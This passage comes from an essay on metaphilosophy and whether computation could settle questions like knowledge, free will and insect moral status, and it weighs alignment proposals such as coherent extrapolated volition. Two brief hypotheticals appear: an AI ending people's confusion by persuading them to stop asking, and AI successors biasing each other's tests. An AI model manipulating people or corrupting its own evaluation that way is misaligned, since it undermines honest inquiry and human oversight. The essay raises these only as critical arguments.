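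If that is right, we could find out what knowledge is by running a program. Researchers could collect people's verdicts on 100,000 stories like Gettier's and train a model to predict their verdicts on others. Even if its predictions were right 99% of the time, this would be a procedure, but I doubt many philosophers would accept its output as the answer to what knowledge is.

One commenter on the post objected that people's brains may use different algorithms. Another said that logic is more than a description of how we think, because when somebody breaks its rules, we conclude that she made a mistake, not that the rules are wrong. A model trained on people's verdicts would learn their mistakes too.

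Timothy Williamson has argued that knowledge can't be broken down into simpler parts. This would explain why the search for an analysis has failed, but 60 years of failure don't prove it. Turing could prove that Hilbert and Ackermann were asking for something impossible because he had defined what they were asking for. Nobody has defined "acceptable analysis of knowledge" precisely enough to prove that none exists.

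### Free will and dissolving the question

Two people who argue about whether a tree falling in an empty forest makes a sound may agree on everything that happens there. The air vibrates and nobody hears it. Once they realise that one of them uses "sound" to mean the vibration and the other uses it to mean the experience of hearing, they have nothing left to find out.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, thinks we should treat some philosophical questions in a similar way. In *Dissolving the Question* (2008), he set free will as an exercise. He wanted readers to work out which mental algorithm produces the puzzle, rather than argue about whether we have free will, and to do so in enough detail that they no longer felt there was a question to answer.

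Yudkowsky's own later explanation is about how people make choices. A simple program for choosing lunch might list an egg sandwich and a cheese sandwich, score them 8 and 6, and pick the egg. With the same inputs, it would pick the egg every time. But it can't compare the sandwiches without listing both as options, so it marks each one "possible" until it has finished. The mark implies that it could have picked the cheese, although its code rules that out. Yudkowsky thinks people have something like the mark but can't see their own code, so physics seems to them to contradict an obvious fact about their choices.

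Philosophers had mostly tried to answer the question directly. Peter van Inwagen argued that if the laws of nature and the distant past fix what we do, our actions aren't up to us, because we control neither the laws nor the past. Harry Frankfurt imagined a man who decides to do something without knowing that a device would have forced him to do it if he had hesitated. The man couldn't have done otherwise, but he still seems responsible. Philosophers have found ways to resist both arguments.

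Judging whether a dissolution has worked is difficult. The feeling that no question remains is poor evidence, since boredom can also produce it. A better test would be whether our brains use the algorithm, and whether it predicts who will find free will puzzling and when. Even then, explaining a belief doesn't always undermine it. A psychologist may be able to explain why children believe that 7 + 5 = 12, but the belief is still true.

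Yudkowsky's explanation may also leave part of the problem unsolved. Somebody who accepts it can still ask whether it is fair to punish a man who was always going to commit his crime. Chalmers thinks that many arguments about free will are partly about words, but that a real disagreement often remains once the words are cleared up. Most philosophers would probably classify Yudkowsky's view as a kind of compatibilism, the view that we can have free will even if prior causes determine our choices. If so, he has given one of the usual answers to the question of free will, along with an explanation of why people ask it.

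The working form of the proposal requires a computation and a reason to accept its output as the answer. Dissolving a question doesn't fit this form, because Yudkowsky wants the question to go away. We could amend the proposal so that the search can also end with a good reason to drop the question. This seems sensible, but it makes a standard for good reasons even more important, because without one an AI could resolve our confusion about insects by persuading us to stop asking.

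### How far philosophers agree

In 2009, David Bourget and Chalmers sent the 30 questions of the first PhilPapers survey to about 2,000 philosophers in 99 leading departments, and about 47% replied. The table gives some of the results. "Other" includes people who were undecided or rejected the question.

| Question | Most popular view | Next | Other views and "other" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The external world | It exists and we can know about it: 82% | Scepticism: 5% | 13% |
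| God | Atheism: 73% | Theism: 15% | 13% |
| Free will | Compatibilism: 59% | Libertarianism (we have free will, and it is incompatible with determinism): 14% | 27%, including 12% for no free will |
| The mind | Physicalism: 57% | Non-physicalism: 27% | 16% |
| Newcomb's problem | Take both boxes: 31% | Take one box: 21% | 47% |
| Ethics | Deontology (duties come first): 26% | Consequentialism (results come first): 24% | 50%, including 18% for virtue ethics |

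Only the view about the external world had more than 80% support. On 23 of the 30 questions, the leading view had less than 60%. When Bourget and Chalmers repeated the survey in 2020, support for compatibilism was again 59%.

In Newcomb's problem, you can take a closed box alone or take it along with an open box containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box only if it expects you to leave the open one. Dai cites the popularity of taking both boxes as evidence that people often can't recognise good philosophy. This is persuasive only to someone who already agrees with him that you should take just the closed box, and the survey can't show which choice is right.

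Chalmers also compares the 23 problems that Hilbert set for mathematicians in 1900 with the problems in Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912). About ten of Hilbert's problems now have clear solutions and seven have partial ones, but none of Russell's has led to universal agreement. Chalmers attributes much of the difference to premises. Mathematicians start from axioms that nearly everyone accepts, whereas a philosopher who dislikes a conclusion can usually reject a premise without much embarrassment. He calls the typical result "sophisticated disagreement", in which both sides improve their theories and neither gives up.

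*Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) points out that academic philosophers now specialise much as scientists do, but that many still doubt whether anyone should settle a philosophical question by trusting an expert. The proposal can explain this doubt. A patient can trust a blood test without understanding it because the laboratory uses an accepted method. A specialist on free will has no accepted method for reaching her answer, so other philosophers want to hear her arguments.

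### Why sciences leave philosophy

The proposal also seems to explain why physics and psychology are no longer parts of philosophy. People found methods for answering questions in both fields, and on this view a question with an accepted method isn't philosophical. According to a commenter on *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, a problem moves from philosophy into mathematics once somebody supplies axioms and a precise statement, and into another science once people have a trusted way to check arguments, such as repeating an experiment.

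Russell had said something similar in 1912. He wrote that as soon as definite knowledge about a subject becomes possible, people stop calling it philosophy and treat it as a separate science. He gave astronomy and psychology as examples. But he thought this only partly explained why philosophy has so few settled results, because some of its questions may be too hard for human minds.

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, gives another version in a comment on *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*. She thinks philosophy is just the subjects in which people don't agree on clear criteria of success, and that a subject stops being philosophy once they agree. She adds that subjects may lack such criteria for partly coincidental reasons, so "philosophy" may not be a very natural category. She would rather begin with a theory of agents and use it to model an agent that reasons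 about philosophy.

The proposal and Kosoy's version are closer than they look. Universal search can find any answer that a machine can check, so if a question has an answer that no procedure could find, even in principle, then no machine could check that answer either.

The two versions classify a question differently when we know what would make an answer right but can't check it. For example, nobody has a method for finding out how many hairs Julius Caesar had on his head when he died, so the question is confusing in the proposal's sense, but it is hardly philosophical. Kosoy's version correctly excludes it, because we know exactly what a correct answer would have to match. Neither version explains why literary critics who argue about whether Hamlet is really mad aren't doing philosophy.

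The computational version adds some useful distinctions. Turing's question ended with a proof that a certain procedure can't exist, and Solomonoff's with a rule that a computer can approximate but never compute exactly. Russell couldn't have described either result in those terms in 1912, because nobody had yet defined what a procedure is. The computational version also makes clear that an engineer still lacks good definitions. AI Impacts' *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom* likewise treats this lack as the main obstacle to automating philosophy, since without good definitions nobody can tell whether an attempt has succeeded.

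As an explanation of why sciences leave philosophy, though, the proposal is close to a tautology. It is like explaining why a man stopped being a bachelor by saying that he married. Chalmers makes this objection to the idea that philosophy loses its questions as people learn to answer them. That idea may explain why the remaining questions are unsettled, but it doesn't explain why free will is still among them and the motion of the planets isn't. He thinks it implausible that this is just luck. He also points out that the new sciences often leave the original question unanswered. Psychologists have discovered a great deal about the mind without settling how it is related to the body.

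We could test the proposal by checking whether a field had its method before it separated from philosophy. Psychology did. Wilhelm Wundt opened his laboratory in Leipzig in 1879, but German psychologists went on working in philosophy departments for decades. In 1913, more than a hundred philosophers signed a petition against giving philosophy chairs to experimental psychologists. Academic politics therefore also had a lot to do with when psychology left.

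A bad method can also be enough for a field to form. Phrenologists claimed to read people's characters from the shapes of their skulls, and by the 1820s they had their own societies and journals.

### Choosing the cases

Turing's definition is an impressive example for the proposal, but we remember it because it succeeded. Dai's historical examples (scientific method, logic and decision theory) have the same problem. If we pick questions because somebody found a method for them, we will find that the philosophers who worked on them were on the way to a method. Knowledge and free will are useful tests because work on them has not produced such a method.

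Hilbert chose problems that mathematicians could hope to prove something about. Russell's list has the opposite bias, since by 1912 the questions with good methods had already left philosophy. A fairer test would follow all the questions on a list that somebody wrote before knowing what would happen to them. Chalmers wishes we had surveys from 1809 and 1909 for much the same reason.

His 2009 survey could serve as a start. None of its 30 questions has gained a generally accepted method in the 17 years since. If each question independently had a 1% chance per year of gaining one, the chance of seeing none by now would be only 0.6%. If the yearly chance were 0.2%, an average wait of 500 years, the chance of seeing none would be 36%. So the rate is probably well below 1% a year, at least for questions still in dispute in 2009. We can't tell from a record like this which questions will take centuries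 and which will never have a method.

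## How to know that a computation answers the question

Suppose someone writes a program to determine whether insects matter morally, and it prints "yes". Before changing which pesticides we use, we would want to know why that output counts as the answer. The explanation would have to include something about what makes a creature matter.

A commenter on *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* raised this as a general problem, the regress objection. If we believe that running computation X would solve a hard philosophical problem Y, then we already seem to have "a great deal of philosophical knowledge", either about Y or about a wider class of problems that includes it. The objector was therefore pessimistic about solving metaphilosophy before people have solved a good number of ordinary philosophical problems. Besides walking, the objector gave other examples of things people could do long before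 they could automate them. People could add before anyone specified an algorithm for addition, and they discovered electricity without a philosophy of science good enough to explain how a reasoner could have discovered it.

Another commenter described a circularity. He would like an AI to solve the problem of qualia, which are what experiences feel like to the person who has them. But to build the AI safely, he would have to specify human values, and he expects that doing so would require assumptions about qualia. Those assumptions would probably affect the AI's answer.

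### Meno's paradox

Plato raised a similar problem in the *Meno*. After several failed attempts to define virtue, Meno asks how Socrates can look for something when he has no idea what it is, and how he would recognise it if he found it.

Socrates replies with a demonstration. He draws a square with sides of two feet and asks a slave boy for the side length of a square with twice the area. The boy tries four feet and then three, but these give areas of 16 and 9 square feet instead of 8. Socrates then draws the diagonal of the original square, and the boy sees that a square built on the diagonal has the right area. Socrates concludes that the boy's soul already knew this and only had to remember it.

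A simpler explanation is that the boy understood "twice the area" and could count, so he could check an answer he had never thought of. For much the same reason, a detective can look for a murderer without knowing who he is. But Socrates has no such check for virtue, and the dialogue ends without a definition of it.

The regress objection is milder than Meno's paradox, because the objector claims only that we need a lot of philosophical knowledge to recognise a good result, not that the search is impossible. The important question is how much we need. Someone who multiplies two large numbers on a calculator doesn't need to know anything about their product beforehand, but she does need a reason to trust calculators.

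We can sometimes choose a process without first knowing which result we want, though a third commenter thought otherwise. For example, we can prefer trial by jury to trial by combat without knowing whether the defendant is guilty, because jurors hear the evidence and a guilty defendant may win a fight. We can also sometimes find out later how well juries did. Since 1989, DNA tests have cleared more than 300 people whom American courts had convicted, but we have no similar test for verdicts about ants.

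### Understanding the class first

Dai replied that we might understand a class of problems before we understand a hard problem within it, and so could hand a complicated decision to an AI with a good decision theory. For example, a shipping company might use such an AI to decide how to reroute 200 ships during a war. The AI's programmers could know almost nothing about shipping, as long as somebody supplied good probabilities and said how much the company valued each outcome.

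This is a fair example of solving a problem without understanding it, but it assumes somebody already has a good decision theory. What reason do we have to trust one?

Part of the reason is a proof. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that anyone whose preferences among gambles obey a few axioms will act as though she is maximising expected utility. One of the axioms, independence, says that if you prefer A to B, you should still prefer A when both options come with the same chance of getting something else instead. This sounds obvious, but in 1953 Maurice Allais published choices like these:

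| | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | $1 million for certain | 89% chance of $1 million, 10% chance of $5 million, 1% chance of nothing |
| Second choice | 11% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing | 10% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing |

Many people take the safer option in the first choice and the riskier one in the second. If *u* is the utility of each prize and nothing has utility 0, the first preference implies that

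0.11 *u*($1 million) > 0.10 *u*($5 million),

and the second implies the opposite. So no assignment of utilities can fit both.

Leonard Savage, who helped develop the theory, made the same pair of choices when Allais put them to him. After thinking about it, he decided he had made a mistake and changed one of his answers. Other people, after thinking about it, have decided that the axiom is wrong. A computer can check the proof from the axioms, but that doesn't settle whether Savage was right to change his mind.

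A decision theory can also give the right answers in cases we already understand and still be wrong. In Newcomb's problem, suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. Evidential decision theory treats your choice as evidence about what is in the closed box, so it values taking that box alone at $990,000 and taking both at $11,000. Causal decision theory counts only what your choice can cause, so it recommends taking both boxes, which gets you $1,000 more whatever the closed box contains. The two theories agree about almost every ordinary decision, so an AI with the wrong one could route ships well for years. A theory of philosophical method would have the same problem, since we want it for unusual questions, where plausible methods are likely to disagree.

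Dai said only that it was "quite possible" to understand the class first, and the analogy supports that. But people developed decision theory by working through many particular gambles, which is closer to the order the objector expected.

### Asking wiser people

Some alignment writers have tried to avoid answering hard questions themselves by specifying whose answer an AI should accept. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should act on what humanity would agree it wanted "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". To settle the insect question, the AI would work out what these improved people would think about ants, so its programmers wouldn't have to know the answer.

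But the programmers would have to specify the computation, and nobody has done so. A person's eventual beliefs may depend on which books she reads first, so "if we knew more" may not pick out a single future. Yudkowsky wanted our wishes "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated", but the programmers would then need to know some of our wishes to work out the others.

Jessica Taylor, a former research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks the idea wrongly assumes that our values carry over easily when our concepts change. Newton's concepts don't map exactly onto Einstein's, and our present concept of pain may not map exactly onto anything in a complete science of the brain. A programmer could choose the translation that distorts the old concept least, but would need a way to measure distortion. Taylor suspects that choosing this measure is a matter of preference that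 rationality can't settle.

Running the computation is a separate problem. Nobody can simulate eight billion improved people, so the AI would have to estimate what they would say. Taylor points out that even with a formal definition, the AI would still be uncertain about what the definition implies. Logical induction assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved yet, but it leaves some choices to the designer, and these can affect the result even after unlimited computing time.

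Yudkowsky considered letting somebody look at the computation's output and veto it. This would probably prevent some obvious disasters, but the person with the veto would lack the improvements that led to the output, and so might reject a good outcome. For example, a judge from 1500 who could veto parts of the present might have rejected votes for women.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, tried to make the computation precise in *A Formalization of Indirect Normativity* (2012). The designer first collects a huge amount of data about one person's brain and behaviour, then defines that person's mind mathematically as whatever the universal prior predicts from those data. Next, the designer describes a simulated room in which the person has an unlimited computer and can think for as long as she likes, consult copies of herself, and build a society of advisers. Eventually the person writes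 down a utility function, and the AI's goal is to maximise it.

The AI doesn't have to run any of this, because we can know something about the result of a calculation that is too long to carry out. For example, 7 raised to the power 10¹⁰⁰ has far too many digits to write down, but its last digit must be 1, because the last digits of the powers of 7 repeat in the cycle 7, 9, 3, 1 and 10¹⁰⁰ is a multiple of 4. Similarly, the AI might be confident that the person in the room would not want everybody dead. Her opinion of ants would probably be much harder to predict, since a long argument rarely has a shortcut like the one for powers of 7.

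Christiano's definition is much more precise than Yudkowsky's, but a precise definition can pick out the wrong thing. In 2016, Christiano argued that some of the short programs in the universal prior might contain civilisations whose members could match the data to influence anyone who relied on the predictions. The designer's definition might then pick out the opinions of a stranger imitating the person she chose.

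Even with the right person in the room, we need a reason to accept what she writes. A reasonable one is that most of us trust the opinions we would have after more thought over those we have now, which is why we sleep on important decisions. But we don't have the same trust in the opinions we would have after hypnosis, or after 10,000 years alone with copies of ourselves. So the designer has to know which changes improve a person's judgement and which only alter it. This takes less knowledge than answering whether ants matter, but it is a large part of what a theory of philosophical method would tell us.

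How good the reason is also depends on what we mean by a correct answer. If "ants matter" just means that we would care about them after enough good thinking, then an accurate account of what we would think answers the question. Otherwise, the account is only evidence. Matthew Adelstein, who writes about ethics, told Forethought in a podcast interview that he expects what is objectively good and what people would want on reflection to converge eventually, but he still leans towards telling AIs to aim for what is objectively good.

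### Models that agree

A commenter on *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* suggested that researchers build a series of better and better models of philosophical reasoning, and check them against each other and against human reasoning that wasn't used to build them. If the models kept agreeing as they improved, the researchers could start to trust them. The models' answers could differ, as long as each model rated the others' answers as acceptable and "not disastrous". The commenter was optimistic that this would work fairly early on, though he described his optimism as poorly justified and possibly a result of motivated reasoning.

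People could start on this proposal now, unlike Yudkowsky's and Christiano's. Someone could train ten language models, ask each one about ants, and have the answers by the end of the week.

Agreement has also helped scientists who had no standard to check against. In the 1840s, the physicist Henri Victor Regnault wanted to know which thermometers to trust at high temperatures. He couldn't compare them with the true temperature, because he needed a thermometer to find it, so he compared thermometers of the same type with each other. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass agreed at the freezing and boiling points of water, where people had set their scales, but gave different readings at higher temperatures. Thermometers filled with air at different densities still agreed closely, so Regnault preferred those.

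But he knew what he was varying. If he had made all his mercury thermometers from the same glass, they would have agreed closely and might all have been wrong. Suppose several models each have an 80% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and we start out thinking yes and no are equally likely. The table shows how confident we should be if the models all agree. The last column allows for a 5% chance that they share a flaw that makes them all wrong.

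| Models that all agree | Chance they are right if their errors are independent | Chance they are right if they may share a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 76% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 86% |
| 10 | 99.9999% | 67% |
| 20 | Almost 100% | 18% |

Unanimity among 20 models is a bad sign. Twenty independent models with these abilities would all be right only about 1% of the time, so a shared flaw is the more likely explanation. Unanimity is less suspicious if the question might be easy, but people don't usually use 20 models to answer easy questions.

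Dai objected that the researchers could easily miss an error because they "didn't know that [they] should test for it". All the models might fail on certain classes of philosophical problems without anyone finding out, because nobody had realised that those problems existed. The commenter's weaker test doesn't help. If ants do matter, the way we treat them may already be a disaster, and models trained on our books might all answer that it is acceptable.

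Researchers could train AIs on different "epistemic constitutions" and look for convergence, an idea discussed in Adelstein's conversation with Forethought. For example, one AI might learn to distrust intuitions about strange cases, and another to give them a lot of weight. If both concluded that ants matter, this would be better evidence than agreement between two copies of the same model. But both would still have learned from much the same human writing. Somebody would also have to decide which constitutions to include, and including enough bad ones would keep the AIs from agreeing.

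Another commenter suggested finding out which views language models settle on when they debate endlessly, but admitted that the result might be closer to dogma than philosophy.

Dai would rather put a group of the best philosophers and AI researchers somewhere safe and let them think without time pressure, handing questions to other reasoning processes when they wanted. He thought this was much less risky than relying on models that agree, and that the details would not be hugely difficult to work out. The commenter doubted that anyone knows how to specify a process that we could run forever with complete confidence in the outcome. I think Dai is right that his group is easy to describe and harder to fault, but he has to choose its members and rules before it can advise him on how to choose them.

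### Methods that recur

The objector also described a hopeful route to solving metaphilosophy. A community of philosophers makes a lot of progress on many problems, with high technical sophistication. Its members notice that a few "generators", translated from one field to another, produce many of the solutions. A generator might turn a philosophical problem into one of several standard forms and then solve that form. Finally, the philosophers find reasons to expect the generators to work on unstudied problems. Those generators would be a solution to metaphilosophy.

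In 1891, Georg Cantor proved that no list can contain every endless sequence of 0s and 1s. Any list leaves out the sequence whose first digit differs from the first digit of the first sequence, whose second digit differs from the second digit of the second, and so on. Russell used a similar argument in 1901 to find a contradiction in set theory, and Gödel and Turing later used versions of it to prove that there are things formal systems and machines can't do.

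William Lawvere showed in 1969 that these arguments have a common form. Suppose the members of a collection could label every way of assigning "yes" or "no" to its members. Lawvere's theorem implies that any rule for changing answers would then leave at least one answer unchanged. But swapping "yes" and "no" changes both, so no such labelling is possible. The theorem gives the sort of reason the objector wanted, because we can use it to tell when this kind of argument will work on a new problem. But logicians found it after decades of solving particular problems, and they could check every solution.

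In ethics, it is harder to check whether a computation answers the question. In the 1950s, John Harsanyi turned the question of which society is best into the question of which one you would choose if you had an equal chance of being anyone in it. Suppose half the people in society A have a welfare of 10 and the other half have 2, while everybody in society B has 5. Harsanyi would choose A, because its average welfare is 6. John Rawls later used a similar choice to argue for making the worst-off people as well off as possible, which favours B. So the two men disagreed about how to solve the problem even after putting it in nearly the same form.

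The translation also runs into trouble with insects, because Harsanyi's method can't start until someone decides whether the chooser could turn out to be an ant. Patrick Schultheiss and colleagues estimated in 2022 that there are about 20 quadrillion ants, or roughly 2.5 million for every person. If the chooser has an equal chance of being any person or ant, she should think about almost nothing but ants. If she can't be an ant, their welfare counts only when it affects people.

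*Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026) argues that the methods of philosophy and science largely overlap. If so, we already have some of the generators, and an AI that can do science should be able to do philosophy. The post also suggests that philosophical progress may be incremental, in which case many copies of an AI could work on small problems at the same time. Dai disagrees because he thinks we understand the methods of science much better than those of philosophy.

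Even if philosophy uses the same methods as science, our reasons for trusting them may not carry over. Scientists prefer simple theories partly because simple theories have made good predictions. A philosopher who says that ants don't matter because this makes ethics simpler can't point to a similar record.

A record of past successes would help, but it would have to be long. If a method had worked on 20 out of 20 philosophical problems, its failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 14%. That estimate also assumes that the new problems are like the old ones. Philosophers mostly learn that a method worked by finding a way to check the answer, so they wouldn't know whether it works on questions whose answers they can't check.

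### How far bootstrapping goes

We can start with a method we only partly trust and use it to find a better one, which is called bootstrapping. For example, people first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly matched what they could feel. But if you keep one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then put both in lukewarm water, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second. People concluded that the thermometer was right and their hands were wrong. They had used their sense of touch to choose an instrument that later corrected it.

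Bootstrapping is a good answer to the strongest form of the regress objection. People built thermometers without first knowing the true temperature of anything, and we can improve how we think about ants without first knowing whether they matter. One commenter on *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* observed that philosophers can make progress without certainty if they have a good predictor of which arguments are sound. The predictor only has to be good enough to start with, as long as people can find and correct its mistakes.

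That condition is hard to meet. Suppose an AI designs the tests for its successor, which designs the tests for the next, and so on. If each step has a 2% chance of introducing a serious error that nobody later corrects, the chance of getting through 35 steps without one is about 49%. An AI that unfairly dismisses insects may also give lower scores to any successor that takes them seriously, so the error could pass every test. Fin Moorhouse, who interviewed Adelstein for Forethought, doubted that such repeated self-evaluation would work well enough. He and Adelstein also discussed whether people could tell if an AI had become better than them at philosophy.

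Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* puts the chance at perhaps 60% that AIs able to work out the truth about major moral questions are possible in principle. We would still have to recognise which AIs could do this. Dai hopes for a breakthrough in metaphilosophy so convincing that everyone agrees with it. Universal agreement would make the breakthrough easier to act on, but a sufficiently persuasive mistake could also convince everyone.

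People can find some philosophical mistakes by looking for contradictions, as they did with the lukewarm water. Suppose somebody believes that a dog's pain matters, that an ant's pain is no different in any relevant way, and that an ant's pain doesn't matter. She can see that she has made a mistake without knowing the right answer. But giving up any one of the three beliefs would remove the contradiction, and she has no equivalent of a thermometer to check which is false. If two friends share her beliefs and each of the three gives up a different one, they will all be consistent but still disagree, and each could train an AI that agrees with her.

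## Framing questions and forming concepts

The three friends at least agree on what they are arguing about. Some critics think philosophers do their main work before anyone can look for a computation to run. Someone who asks which computation would show whether an ant's pain matters has already decided that "pain" and "mattering" are the right things to ask about.

### Asking and dividing

A commenter on *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* denied that philosophers are good at answering questions and called philosophy an "asker and slicer". He thought philosophers' debates were useful mainly for showing where a big question can be divided. He gave John Searle's Chinese room as one example of a good question without a satisfactory answer. Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese but replies to Chinese messages by following a rulebook, and concluded that a computer following the same rules wouldn't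 understand Chinese either. Many people who reject that conclusion still find the case worth arguing about.

The question of whether insects matter is easy to split into smaller ones. Biologists have no method for finding out whether bees matter, but they can find out whether a bee will put up with harm for a reward. In 2022, Matilda Gibbons and colleagues reported that bumblebees were more willing to use an uncomfortably hot feeder if it held sweeter sugar water than the cool one. Other biologists could check whether injured insects tend their wounds, and whether they stop when given painkillers. But even with a complete set of such results, we couldn't conclude whether insects matter unless we had a reason to think that the answers to the smaller questions together answer the original one. The biologists' methods don't supply that reason, so philosophers still have to look for one.

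In the proposal's terms, a slice is a part of the question that has a procedure, and the account of how the slices fit together is the reason to accept the output. The commenter's view is therefore closer to Dai's than it sounds. He also granted that a few philosophers had been versatile enough to both slice and answer a question, and gave truth tables as his example. A truth table for an argument about three statements has eight rows, one for each combination of true and false. The argument is valid if no row makes all the premises true and the conclusion false. Anybody can fill in the table, so truth tables are a clear case of philosophers finding a procedure.

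Another commenter called philosophy the "mother" discipline and regarded physics as largely the philosophy of matter, so he thought philosophers had answered a great deal. This is mostly a dispute about who gets the credit. A third commenter thought that philosophers propose plenty of answers but fail to convince each other, and he pointed out that agreement is no use unless the agreed answer is right.

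The objection still exposes a gap. The working form of the proposal begins with "taking a question" but includes no advice on where to find one or how to tell a good question from a bad one.

### Definitions and counterexamples

The traditional way to clarify a question is conceptual analysis, in which philosophers repeatedly propose a definition, look for counterexamples, and revise it, as they did with knowledge. A definition is too weak if it includes something of the wrong kind, and too strong if it excludes something of the right kind.

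Suppose we want to define "fish". "Animal that lives in water" lets in crabs, so we add a backbone. That still lets in whales, but whether a whale is a counterexample depends on whom we ask. In 1818, a jury in New York had to decide whether whale oil was fish oil, because the state charged a fee for inspecting fish oil and a merchant named Samuel Judd refused to pay it. The naturalist Samuel Mitchill testified that whales are not fish, but the jury decided that they are.

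If the aim is to capture what people mean by a word, the jury may well have been right, since many New Yorkers called whales fish. The naturalists wanted a concept that would help them make predictions. Someone who groups whales with mammals can predict that a whale she has never seen will breathe air and feed its young on milk.

Carnap called this second activity explication, which means replacing a loose concept with a sharper one. "Fish" was one of his examples. He thought the new concept should be similar to the old one, exact, useful for stating general laws, and simple, though simplicity mattered least. Turing's definition of a procedure meets these standards very well.

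Explication fits the proposal better than analysis does, because it can produce something to compute where ordinary usage is vague. But explication also makes it easier to change the subject. A neurologist might define pain as a certain pattern of activity in the cerebral cortex. Her definition could be exact, simple and useful in hospitals. Ants have no cortex, so by her definition they feel no pain. People worried about ants would reply that they had been asking about something else. Carnap's standards don't settle how similar the new concept has to be to the old one.

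An old puzzle about analysis is that we seem to learn nothing new from a definition that captures exactly what we already meant, but if we do learn something new, it is hard to see how we could have meant it all along. Part of the answer is that people can apply a concept without being able to state the rule they follow. They can also know a definition without being able to apply it. A commenter on *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* observed that memorising the French theorists Deleuze and Guattari's definition of a "rhizome" does little to help anyone apply it. A machine with a dictionary of good definitions might also struggle to apply them.

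### Making a question definite enough to program

June Ku, who programmed MetaEthical.AI, a formal theory of ethics for AI, thinks philosophers basically do one of two things. They use conceptual analysis to turn an unclear question into a well-defined empirical or mathematical one, or they reason about what we ought to do, feel or believe. The first is close to the working form of the proposal, since it ends with a question that somebody could investigate by known methods. The second doesn't end with such a question, and a precise definition of "ought" wouldn't by itself make anyone stop using a pesticide.

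In the theory of meaning that Ku uses, a concept has an intension, which is roughly a function that takes a possible world (a complete way things could have been) and returns whatever the concept picks out there. "Creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" may pick out the same animals in our world, but they differ in meaning because there could have been a creature with only one of these organs. A correct analysis has to match the concept in every possible world, so philosophers can use imaginary cases as counterexamples.

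If the intension of our concept of pain covers ants, then the concept and the facts about ants already determine the answer to whether ants feel pain, even if nobody can work it out yet. Framing the question would then be a kind of discovery. But people may have developed the concept without any rule for creatures so unlike themselves. The intension would then be undefined for ants until somebody extended it, and two people could extend it differently without either making a mistake.

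Ku's program shows what it can take to make an unclear question definite. It takes a complete causal model of the world and of the human brains in it, and works out which decision procedure each brain implements. Then it considers many ways each person might develop, and gives more weight to those that better satisfy the person's own standards for deciding what to value. Changes caused by noise, bias or mere association count against a possible future self. Finally, it combines the results into a goal for an AI.

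Nobody could run this program. Ku knows of only one quantity in it that no computer can calculate, the length of the shortest program that would produce given data. Ku thinks a finite approximation could replace it. The rest is computable but would take an unimaginably long time. About 42% of the procedures had an automated test, mostly the simpler ones, because code written for an infinitely powerful computer is hard to test on a real one.

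How the work went is probably more informative than the program itself. Early on, Ku often expected a component to be straightforward, then found that defining it required more philosophical progress. These gaps became rarer until only technical details were left, and eventually those were resolved too. This is some evidence that trying to specify a computation is a good way to find out what is unclear about a question, because definitions in a programming language can't be vague.

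However, it does accept a precise definition of the wrong thing, and only the programmer judged that the philosophical gaps were gone. Ku invites readers to point out any function that we don't know how to compute, which would reveal missing steps but not mistaken ones. Ku also suggests checking whether our concept of "ought" matches the theory in the program. This test would be useful, but it relies on a theory of what concepts are, and a mistake in that theory could affect both the program and the test.

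### Dividing the world into parts

Thane Ruthenis, in *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom*, goes further and makes finding new concepts the core of philosophical reasoning. On this view, reasoning philosophically about a domain means finding assumptions that let people divide it into parts they can study separately. The result is an ontology, a set of concepts for describing the domain. A good ontology is much more compact than a full description, allows accurate predictions, and works for almost everything in the domain. Chemists, for example, can describe almost any reaction in terms of atoms and molecules.

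The formal model comes from John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who studies why different minds arrive at similar concepts. Let *L*₁ to *L*ₙ be low-level facts about some system, and let *H* be a high-level description. *H* does its job if

P(*L*₁, …, *L*ₙ | *H*) = P(*L*₁ | *H*) × … × P(*L*ₙ | *H*),

at least approximately. In words, once we know *H*, learning some of the low-level facts tells us nothing more about the others.

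Suppose a woman is studying a field with many ant nests. Half the nests belong to a species in which 90% of the ants sting when touched, and half to a species in which 10% do. She has never heard of species. She picks a nest, touches 100 ants one after another, and records whether each one stings. These records are *L*₁ to *L*₁₀₀.

At first she should give the next ant a 50% chance of stinging. If it stings, the nest probably belongs to the fierce species, and the chance that the following ant will sting rises to 82%. But if she already knew the nest belonged to the fierce species, the chance would be 90% both before and after the sting. So the species works as *H*. Knowing the type of soil helps less. The table assumes that the fierce species has 80% of the nests on sand.

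| What she knows about the nest | Chance that the first ant stings | Chance that the second stings if the first did |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 82% |
| It is on sand | 74% | 88% |
| It belongs to the fierce species | 90% | 90% |

Soil improves her predictions, but the ants still carry information about each other, which is a sign that she is missing a better concept.

The equation is too permissive by itself. If *H* were the list of all 100 results, nothing would be left to learn and the equation would hold trivially. An ontology must be compact, which rules out such a list, and Wentworth's theory also requires that *H* be recoverable when any one of the low-level facts is missing. She can identify the species with near certainty from 99 ants, but she can't determine from them whether the last one stung.

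Ruthenis separates finding *H* from using it. Once the woman has the concept of a species, she can predict about 90 stings from a fierce nest, or identify a nest from a few stings. Engineers do something similar when they turn the specification for a nuclear reactor into instructions for manufacturers. This may take great skill, but it isn't philosophical reasoning, because somebody has already worked out the concepts. Long division also uses existing concepts.

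The essay doesn't give an algorithm for finding *H*. Ruthenis suspects that people guess at ways of dividing a domain and discard the bad ones, using many concrete examples and some unknown shortcuts. This would fit the fact that finding a good model often takes a whole field of scientists, while one competent engineer can apply it.

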